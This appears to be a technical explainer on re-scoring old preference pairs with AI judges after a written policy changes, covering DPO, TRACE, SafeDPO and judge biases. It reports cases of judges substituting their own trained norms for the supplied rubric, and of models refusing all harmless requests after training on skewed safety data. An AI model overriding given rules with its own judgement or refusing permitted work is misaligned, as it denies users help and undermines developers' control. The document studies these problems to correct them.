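# Re-scoring existing preference pairs under a revised policy with AI judges

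## What preference pairs record and what a policy change does to them

Developers teach language models how to respond using preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The people who label the pairs follow guidelines based on a written policy that sets out how the model should answer. Companies call this policy a content policy, a specification or a constitution. When a company revises it, the pairs already collected keep their old labels. One remedy is re-scoring, in which a language model, called an AI judge, judges the old pairs again under the revised policy. The developer then trains on the re-scored pairs without generating any new responses.

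### From two answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. A contractor saw one prompt with four to nine responses, most of them from an earlier fine-tuned version of the model, and ranked them. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. The rankings used for training covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even new labels made under unchanged instructions are noisy.

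A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes a preference pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models' answers. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers chose the longer one.

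To turn such choices into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The hidden score, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so pairs cannot determine the absolute level of any score, as Liu and colleagues point out. Two bad answers give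 the same probability as two good ones if the difference in their scores is the same.

A reward model is a network trained to estimate $r$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

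Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For the penalised objective just described, the best possible language model has an exact formula, and one can rearrange that formula to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What is left is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

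$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally a copy of the starting model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $D$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference model.

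Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair gets more weight in training the more strongly the model currently ranks its two answers in the opposite order to the label. This directs training toward the model's mistakes when the label is correct, but it does harm when the label is outdated, because the pair gets the most weight if the model already favours the answer the developer now wants.

### A verdict without its reason

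Both losses take only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response as inputs, so neither uses the guidelines or the labeller's reason for the choice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that each datapoint "records a choice, not the rationale behind it".

The label on the South African pair doesn't record why the person preferred one reply. They may have cared about the right name, the remark about dates, the advice to check, or just length. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe in *From Weights to Words* that the standard Bradley-Terry set-up treats all such differences as equally plausible causes. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that class sizes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but the choice alone is consistent with either explanation.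 Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a case from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help a user in another country. Labels like these don't show that the phone number was the reason for the preference.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) sets the task of working backwards from the labels to the rule, by finding a short list of plain-language principles from which a language model can reproduce the labels on a given set of pairs. Clifford and colleagues tried this on three datasets with six model set-ups. A model that received the principles matched 64.5% of held-out labels on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Human labellers often disagree, so some of that shortfall is presumably noise, but noise is a poorer explanation for their other results.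 With the principles held fixed, a simple majority vote over them agreed with the prompted model on only 73% of pairs. Different models could also draw different principles from the same data and still reproduce the labels about equally well. Since several rules fit the same labels, we cannot tell from the labels alone which of them people applied.

When the written policy is edited, therefore, nothing in the dataset marks the pairs whose labels are now outdated. The usual check, testing the reward model on held-out pairs, can also miss the problem, because those pairs were labeled in the same period as the training data.

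Developers routinely revise their policies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's written policy has changed substantially since its first version in 2024. It attributes most updates to public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety rules, and new products, and acknowledges that "model training may lag behind Model Spec updates". Even within one project, the rules used for labelling can differ from those used for evaluation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Developers also reuse public datasets, such as UltraFeedback, whose labels follow someone else's rules.

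Mu and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built on outdated safety data, and it refused too many harmless requests. In a second case from the same project, safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training set, and on harmless prompts it held three times as many examples favouring a refusal as examples marking one down. The first language model trained with that reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The cause was a lack of counter-examples rather than outdated labels, but the result suggests that even a small batch of outdated refusal labels could tilt a dataset in the same direction.

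### Four pairs and one changed rule

Suppose a developer's old written policy required the model to refuse medical questions, and the revised policy requires it to give general information, with cautions about when to seek professional help. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, a user with severe anxiety, to introduce TRACE, a method for updating a model from its old preference pairs. Four invented pairs show what the developer's revision does.

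| Pair | Prompt | Chosen under the old written policy | Rejected under the old written policy | Right label under the revised written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together? | A refusal to discuss medical matters | Most adults can, at the doses on the packet; people with ulcers or kidney disease should ask a pharmacist first | The informative answer is chosen, the refusal rejected |
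| Chest pain | My chest has felt tight since this morning. What should I do? | A refusal to discuss medical matters | It is probably stress, so sleep it off | Neither response is acceptable |
| Fever | How do I bring down a mild fever? | Rest, fluids, a standard medicine at the packet dose, and a list of warning signs | Drink water, and see a doctor if it lasts | Unchanged |
| Email | Make this email to my landlord more polite. | A courteous rewrite | A rewrite that loses the request | Unchanged |

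The painkiller pair is a clear example of a changed pair, one whose correct label differs from its old label. If the old label is kept, training on the pair teaches the model to do what the revised written policy forbids.

The chest pain pair is harder to relabel because both responses violate the revised written policy. Swapping its labels would teach the model to send a person with a possible heart attack to bed. Keeping them would teach it to refuse, which the developer no longer wants. A labeller who had to pick one response would still pick the refusal as less harmful, so the label would stay the same. The preference pair format cannot record that both responses are violations.

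In the fever pair, both answers broke the old rule. The labeller had to choose anyway and went by the quality of the advice, so the label happens to be right under the revised rule too. Another labeller might have preferred the vaguer answer because it was closer to a refusal, and that label would now be wrong. In either case, the stored data would not record the labeller's reason.

The email pair is included because a general dataset probably contains many more pairs like it than like the others. In the InstructGPT data, only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts were annotated as sensitive content. A procedure that corrects pairs like the painkiller one but mislabels a few per cent of the unrelated pairs could easily make the dataset worse.

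### Three responses to an edit

The developer can have people relabel the pairs under the revised policy. The same people read the policy and apply it, so the labels reflect human judgement about what the new wording means. But Mu and colleagues call relabelling expensive and slow, and Sen Sharma and colleagues call it "economically prohibitive" at large scale, though they assert this to motivate their method and do not measure it.

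Re-scoring with an AI judge replaces only the labels and keeps the prompts, responses and training procedure. It is attractive mainly because it is cheap and quick to repeat. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling with people.

The remaining option is to stop storing the rules in preference pairs. Mu and colleagues broke a written policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it judges the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of those probabilities gives a score. Reinforcement learning adds this score to that of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. When the rules change, the developer edits the statements, and the edit applies at once to every response the model produces in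 training. The method used human labels for only 518 completions. In human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%, compared with 100% and 84.7% for a model trained on human safety labels.

That is a strong result for rule-based rewards, but the main comparison was with newly collected human labels. It did not include old pairs re-scored under the new rules, so it does not rank the two AI methods. Mu and colleagues also expect their approach to be harder to apply where quality is difficult to define with explicit rules, as with a good essay. Preference pairs can record that kind of judgement, which is one reason to repair them instead of discarding them.

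### What is new when the pairs already exist

AI feedback based on written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic had a model produce two responses to each of many harmful prompts, then asked a model which response was better according to a principle from a short list. The answers became preference pairs for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the researchers trained a reward model on both sets of labels. *Constitutional AI* lists four motives, one of which was to avoid collecting new human labels "when altering the objective". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback began with pairwise preferences of this kind and later spread to evaluation and to rewards based on written rubrics.

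Lee and colleagues then tested whether AI labels could replace human ones in existing comparison datasets. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same data, then used each to train a language model. Human evaluators preferred the two language models equally often on summaries and showed no significant preference on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, compared with 76% from the model trained with human labels.

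That experiment is mechanically very close to re-scoring but differs in what counts as a correct label. Lee and colleagues kept the task and its standards the same, so they could measure their AI judge by how often it agreed with the dataset's human labels. *Constitutional AI* allowed the rules to change but used newly generated responses, which a developer can produce again after each revision. Re-scoring under a revised written policy applies new rules to old responses, so the developer can't measure the judge by its agreement with the old labels and has no new responses to use. The old responses come from models that predate the revision, and if those models mostly refused medical questions, the dataset may contain few sound medical answers for the judge to choose.

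Agreement with the old labels also no longer measures a judge's accuracy. Under the revised policy, an accurate judge reverses the old label on the painkiller pair and keeps it on the email pair. High overall agreement might mean that the revision affected few pairs, or that the judge failed to apply it. To find out which, the developer needs people to relabel a sample of the old pairs using the revised written policy.

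## How an AI judge applies the revised policy to an old pair

Re-scoring consists of many separate requests to a language model. Each request contains the revised written policy or a clause from it, the old prompt, one or both old responses, an instruction, and a format for the answer. For the painkiller pair, the developer could send this:

> Decide whether two responses follow the rule below. Judge by the rule alone, even if you would have written a different one.
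>
> Rule: Answer medical questions with general information, and say when to seek professional help. Do not refuse a question only because it is medical.
>
> Question: Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?
>
> Response A: I'm sorry, but I can't discuss medical matters.
>
> Response B: Most adults can, at the doses on the packet. People with ulcers or kidney disease should ask a pharmacist first.
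>
> For each response, quote the words of the rule that support your verdict, then write COMPLIES, VIOLATES or UNCLEAR. Then write which response follows the rule better: A, B, TIE or NEITHER. Write NEITHER if both violate the rule.

The correct output marks A as a violation and B as compliant, and chooses B. The request leaves out the old label, which marked the refusal as preferred, because including it may bias the judge towards the same choice. The developer should also randomise which response comes first. If the old chosen response always came first, a judge biased towards the first response would reproduce the old labels.

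### The rule text and the answer format

The developer can send the judge the whole written policy or only the clause that changed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave each judge the complete OpenAI Model Spec with one question and one response. Sending a single clause costs less and keeps the judge focused on the rule that changed, but the judge can't see exceptions elsewhere in the policy, such as a clause on emergencies that might determine which response is better in the chest pain pair.

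*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own compliance tests, which supplement the full policy text with a short rubric stating what compliance means for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe write that the full text should suffice in theory, but that the rubrics made grading more accurate in practice. Researchers reviewed the rubrics for all 596 prompts by hand, which would hardly be feasible for tens of thousands of old pairs. A developer who re-scores them would more likely write one rubric per kind of question, or put a few human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt, as the Skywork team did for its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

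For TRACE, Sen Sharma and colleagues used the written policy as the judge's prompt. One of their revised policies describes each rule by how it changed, with tags such as "Retained" and "Inverted". That helps a person compare versions, but the judge needs only the current rule, and mentioning the old one could lead the judge to follow it instead.

The answer format also matters. Guo and Wolfe's grader gives a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale, and only 6 and 7 count as compliant, but scores can depend on how the levels are numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels, kept the definitions, and converted the resulting scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals more closely than two identical runs matched each other, and the change affected every judge to some degree. Named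 verdicts such as COMPLIES avoid this problem. Asking the judge to quote the decisive words of the rule also lets a person check whether it used the rule. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for judging by written policies supplied in the prompt, requires the judge to identify every violated rule.

### Separate verdicts and direct choices

The sample prompt combines two designs that developers often use separately. In the first, the judge decides whether each response complies with the policy. For example, in the *TRACE* code released by Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o checks both responses in a pair against the revised written policy. In the second, the judge sees both responses and chooses the better one. An accurate judge would produce the following results on the four invented pairs.

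| Pair | Separate verdicts (old chosen, old rejected) | Forced choice between A and B | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Violates, complies | The informative answer | Nothing |
| Chest pain | Violates, violates | The refusal, as less harmful | The forced choice hides that both are violations |
| Fever | Complies, complies | The fuller answer | Separate verdicts don't rank the two |
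| Email | Complies, complies | Whichever rewrite the judge likes | Separate verdicts don't rank the two, and the forced choice has no basis in the rule |

The chest pain pair shows why the judge should be allowed to answer NEITHER. Sen Sharma and colleagues use "False Dichotomy Problem" to describe the assumption that the rejected response must be right if the chosen one breaks the new rule. The email pair shows why the judge should also be allowed to answer TIE. A rule about medicine gives no reason to prefer either rewrite, so a judge that has to pick one will replace the human preference with its own, even though the revision didn't affect that preference.

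Separate verdicts discard differences in quality among compliant answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models they tested declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safe alternatives and others only refused, but the compliance check passed them all. Pairs with two acceptable answers may be very common. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Jia, Song and colleagues had two annotators review 50 pairs of answers to creative and everyday requests, and both answers were acceptable in over 92% of cases. The researchers had already removed pairs that users had marked as "both bad", so the figure overstates the share in an unfiltered dataset.

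A separate verdict also depends on how strict the judge is. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written policies, found gaps above 0.09 between two judges' scores for the same model and policy. Much of this difference cancels in a direct comparison, because a strict judge is strict with both responses. Errors also add up when the developer needs two verdicts per pair. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right for 81% of pairs.

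Asking the judge for both a compliance verdict on each response and a preference between them recovers most of what is lost by asking for only one. It also exposes contradictions, such as when the judge finds only A compliant but prefers B. A developer can send those pairs to a person.

### Order, repetition, votes and soft labels

Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. The usual control is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or asking a person, if the preference flips with the order. In re-scoring, recording these flips separately from TIEs that the judge gave in both orders helps keep evidence about the judge apart from evidence about the pair.

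Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges with downloadable weights. Averaging over both orders of the answers raised mean agreement with human labels on eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, averaging lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias had been partly masking a length bias there, which averaging over both orders doesn't correct.

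Repeated sampling reduces the effect of random variation. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores for each response. But a consistent bias in the judge will affect all five scores, so stable verdicts are not necessarily accurate.

A majority vote across different models can cancel errors that the models don't share. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority about 90% of the time. Real judges make some of the same errors, so the gain is smaller. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that panels and order reversal reduce variation among judges but don't remove their common biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. This is a particular risk in re-scoring, because the old responses may come from an earlier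 model by the judge's own developer.

A verdict also discards how close the decision was. If the judge's developer exposes token probabilities, one can keep that information as a soft label. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, averaged over both orders, it is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{A} \mid y_1 \text{ shown as A}) + P(\text{B} \mid y_1 \text{ shown as B})\big]$$

Suppose the judge gives the informative painkiller answer a probability of 0.95 when it appears first and 0.65 when it appears second. The soft label $p$ is the average, 0.80. Training then minimises $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which here means $d$ is about 1.39. With a hard label, training keeps pushing the scores apart. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels like this.

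Soft labels can hide the fact that both responses in a pair violate the policy. If the judge gives NEITHER a probability of 0.70, A 0.27 and B 0.03, rescaling the last two to sum to one gives A 0.90 and makes it look like a confident winner, so the developer has to store the probability of NEITHER separately. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually makes one verdict nearly certain before the judge states it. Sampling several complete judgments and counting the verdicts gives a more useful estimate of these probabilities.

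### Length bias and signals inside the judge

Length bias varies from judge to judge. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI choices on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. People showed no significant preference for length. Judges built on Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, but Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, hardly did. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions, so a developer can't count on such an instruction to remove the bias.

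A bias toward longer answers would push a judge toward the correct choice on the painkiller pair, where the compliant answer is longer than the refusal. A judge could therefore look accurate on a sample of such pairs without applying the rule. If the policy were next revised to favor shorter answers, the same bias would produce errors.

Some judges' internal activations can be used to predict the human label more accurately than their verdicts do. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from these activations. On adversarial LLMBar, the probe reached 84.6%, compared with 45.6% for the same judges' verdicts. Much of that gain could come from length, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, while a control with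 shuffled labels scored 50.7%.

The probe's advantage was much smaller on data like that used for re-scoring. On safety preferences from PKU, the source of TRACE's pairs, the probe scored 64.7% and the order-averaged verdict 60.8%. On Anthropic's human preference data, the probe did slightly worse than the verdict. It also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. A probe needs human labels, and after a policy change these must be new, because a probe trained on the old labels would learn the old rule.

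### When the judge's training contradicts the new text

A judge may apply norms from its own training instead of the text in the prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of AI judging, cites evidence that judges often rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one supplied. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from recent models. One judge ignored an explicit rubric and rewarded an answer for being in English because that matched the user's language. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer because it didn't call a filter a necessary safeguard, though the rubric didn't require it to.

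Jia and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles re-scoring. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote criteria that would favour the first answer and others that would favour the second. Each pair could then appear twice, once with a correct label that matched the voter's original choice and once with one that contradicted it. On topics held out for testing, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% when the criteria matched the original choice and 89.3% when they contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 95.1% to 83.3%. The error rate more than doubled for GPT-4.1 and more than tripled for Gemini.

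In re-scoring, the judge would make errors at a higher rate on the changed pairs. If GPT-4.1's rates carried over to 10,000 pairs, including 500 changed pairs, the judge would correct about 450 of the changed pairs and mislabel about 410 of the other 9,500. Allowing the judge to answer TIE on pairs that the revision doesn't affect would prevent many of those new errors.

Real policies are probably harder to apply than these criteria, which GPT-4o tailored to each pair. When Jia and colleagues replaced some of the criteria with ones favouring the other answer, without changing the correct label, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the contradicting set dropped to 72.1%. A long policy often has clauses that similarly favour different answers.

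Two studies of safety judges seem to disagree about how much a new text can change a verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, three of them built specially for safety. It kept the input fixed, changed the definition of "unsafe", and counted how many verdicts changed. Some new definitions conflicted with common training, for example by permitting sexual content or prohibiting neutral information about a sensitive subject. The judges mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe. But they could use new facts. An explanation of unfamiliar slang raised their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.06.

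Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that verdicts changed much more often. Their judges assessed records of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient version of one written policy. Switching versions changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. But both versions covered the same risks and differed only in threshold, for example "any violation" versus "clear and significant violations". Relaxing a standard that the judge already accepts is plausibly easier than reversing what counts as a violation, so the two results are compatible. A developer should expect more trouble from a revision that reverses a norm than from one that adjusts its strictness.

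By this reasoning, the medical revision may be fairly easy for a judge to apply, since many current models already give general health information. A revision requiring refusals where the judge would normally help would be a harder test. So would one of the TRACE texts, which calls for sharp, even confrontational criticism where the old written policy prohibited personal attacks.

Small judges can fail more simply, by responding too little to changes in their input. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical grading criteria and left the answers unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. The correct rate is not necessarily 100%, because another small model wrote the reversed criteria and some answers may fail both versions. Still, when the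 researchers kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. This suggests general insensitivity to the input more than a bias toward an older norm.

The wording of the prompt may help a little in getting a judge to apply the revised policy. Alloula and colleagues predicted that judges would follow a new definition more readily if the verdicts were arbitrary labels such as 1 and 2, because "safe" and "unsafe" carry associations from training. The TRACE prompts open by calling the model a "safety evaluation judge", which invites those associations. Asking plainly whether a response follows a rule seems better.

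Training the judge is a stronger remedy. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with explicit criteria in both directions. It scored 97.9% with matching criteria and 97.2% with contradicting ones, which almost closed the gap. *SingGuard* (2026) uses a similar method for safety filters. Its training examples repeat the same content under different sets of rules, with the correct label recomputed for each set.

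Even a judge that follows the revised policy may change its verdicts when only the wording changes. Weng and colleagues also reworded the written policy without altering its meaning, and three annotators certified each rewrite as equivalent. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. Moving exceptions to the front of the document had the largest effect on three of the four small judges tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no change beyond that variation. If a revision affects 5% of pairs, a judge with a 9% wording effect could produce more false changes than real ones. Before re-scoring, a developer can run a sample under the old text, the revised text and an equivalent rewording of the revised text. Verdicts under the first two should differ only where the rule changed, and verdicts under the last two should be the same.

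### When judges disagree about the same text

Capable judges can also interpret the same written policy differently. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the Model Spec to 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers had deliberately generated difficult questions that set two values against each other, so ordinary pairs should produce less disagreement.

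Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the policy text, not from oversight. In one case, a user asked how a bank scores loan applications, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude accepted it, but o3 called it financial advice without the required disclaimer. In another, a user requested a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and Claude objected to the omissions while o3 did not. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so adjusting a threshold would not have reconciled them. A majority vote would have produced a label in each case but left the policy text unclear.

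### Using disagreements to clarify the written policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for finding such gaps. Experts label a small set of examples under a written policy, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then examine the mismatches, ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the policy's wording and repeat the process. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

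The fever pair shows how the procedure could apply to re-scoring. One response is "Drink water, and see a doctor if it lasts". An expert might call it a violation because it names no warning signs, while the judge marks it as compliant and quotes the clause's words "say when to seek professional help". Both readings are reasonable, so the experts have to decide which one they meant. If they want warning signs, they can add that requirement to the clause and run the judge again.

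A mismatch doesn't always mean the wording is at fault. Guo and Wolfe's team wrote sample responses that people labelled as compliant or not, then compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. They reviewed each disagreement by hand to see whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. If the judge ignored a clear rule because of an existing tendency, rewriting the rule to correct the judge could make the text worse for people.

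*PReMISE* (2026) edits the rubric until a fixed judge gives high scores to the responses that people would accept. The edits may end up fitting that judge's quirks, particularly as Weng and colleagues found that rearrangement alone can change verdicts. The developer should therefore test each new wording on examples not used in the editing. The people who supply fresh labels must also work from the final wording, because otherwise they and the judge would be applying different rules.

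## Sorting pairs into keep, reverse, reject both or drop

After the AI judge has checked both responses against the revised policy, the developer has to decide what to do with the pair. Swapping the labels whenever the old chosen response now breaks the rules is a mistake, because the old rejected response may break them too. Sen Sharma and colleagues named this mistake the False Dichotomy Problem.

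One of the policy changes that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested could leave both responses in a pair in violation. The old policy required the model to refuse specific medical advice and refer the user to a professional. The revised policy keeps that rule and also forbids any description of alternative medicines. Suppose the chosen response to a question about insomnia declines to recommend a treatment, suggests a doctor, and mentions that some people use homeopathic drops. The rejected response recommends a dose of a sleeping pill. The chosen response now violates the policy, but the rejected one still does too, so swapping the labels would teach the model to recommend sleeping pills.

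### The four cases

TRACE avoids this error by using a verdict on each response. The two verdicts for a pair can combine in four ways, and Sen Sharma and colleagues assign one of three actions to each combination.

| Old chosen response | Old rejected response | TRACE's action | Effect on the pair | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Violates | Retain | Keeps the old order | None of the four |
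| Complies | Complies | Retain | Keeps the old order | Fever, email |
| Violates | Complies | Invert | Swaps chosen and rejected | Painkiller |
| Violates | Violates | Punish | Makes both responses less probable | Chest pain |

When both responses in a pair violate the revised policy, as in the chest pain example, TRACE can also have a language model write a compliant answer. This goes beyond re-scoring because it adds a new response.

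The developer has to store the action with each pair. The code that Sen Sharma and colleagues released writes one version of the data with the action and another, for ordinary DPO, with only the prompt and the two responses. Anyone training on the second version should remove the both-violate pairs first.

The kind of edit roughly predicts which cases to expect. Suppose the chosen response obeyed the old rule and the rejected one broke it. If the developer makes the rule stricter, the rejected response still fails, and the pair becomes both-violate if the chosen response now fails too. If the developer inverts the rule, many pairs need reversing. If the developer relaxes the rule, the chosen response usually still complies, and the rejected one may now comply as well.

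People can measure this mix on a sample before the developer pays for a full run. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar step in content moderation. Experts relabel an existing reference set under the new policy, and the team charts how many items moved from each old label to each new one. For preference pairs, the same kind of chart would show roughly how many to reverse and how many have no acceptable response.

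### When both responses comply

When both responses comply, TRACE keeps the old order because there is "no new preference signal" (Sen Sharma and colleagues, slides). That is reasonable for the email pair, where the medical rule never affected the choice, but it is a poor reason to keep the order when the old label depended on a rule the developer has since repealed.

Suppose the revised medical rule allowed the model to give general information but did not require it. In the painkiller pair, both the refusal and the informative answer would then comply. TRACE would retain the pair with the refusal still marked as chosen, although the labeller probably chose it only because the old rule required it. A developer who lifts a ban on medical answers presumably wants some medical answers, and this pair would keep training the model not to give them.

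The written policy that Sen Sharma and colleagues used with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, contains permissions of this kind. For example, it allows content about financial crime if it is clearly educational and has suitable disclaimers. Such an exception can make an old rejected answer compliant without making the refusal a violation. But under another clause, which has little to do with the exception, answers should offer constructive alternatives where possible, so a strict judge might fail a bare refusal and reverse the pair.

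The damage from a wrongly retained pair depends on the training method. TRACE, the 2026 algorithm from Sen Sharma and colleagues, uses retained pairs mainly to hold the model close to its earlier behaviour, which on this prompt is a refusal. It also puts some retained pairs, in their old order, into a small batch that represents the desired behaviour, and uses that batch to weight the other updates. Ordinary DPO would train on the old order directly.

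A developer can find the doubtful labels by running the judge on each pair again under the old written policy. If both responses also complied with the old policy, as in the email pair, the labeller had no reason under it to prefer either, and the label is probably a judgement of quality worth keeping. In every other case the old rule could have influenced the choice, as in the painkiller pair, where only the informative answer broke it, and the fever pair, where both answers did.

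Those doubtful pairs need a second, pairwise judgement under the revised policy. The judge sees both compliant responses and picks the one that better serves the policy, including any general clauses on helpfulness. If the judge returns TIE, dropping the pair is safer than keeping a label that may reflect a repealed rule. Restricting the comparison to doubtful pairs leaves the sound human preferences in the other pairs untouched.

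### How SafeDPO reorders pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use almost the same sorting rule for a different purpose. Their training data, about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, contain separate annotations for which response is more helpful and whether each response is safe. SafeDPO starts from the helpfulness label and edits the pair according to the safety labels. With $h = 1$ for an unsafe response and $h = 0$ for a safe one, the transformation is

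$$T(x,y_w,y_l,h_w,h_l)=\begin{cases}(x,y_w,y_l) & \text{if } h_w=0\\(x,y_l,y_w) & \text{if } h_w=1 \text{ and } h_l=0\\ \varnothing & \text{if } h_w=1 \text{ and } h_l=1\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that SafeDPO drops the pair. Ordinary DPO then trains on the remaining pairs, with an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart.

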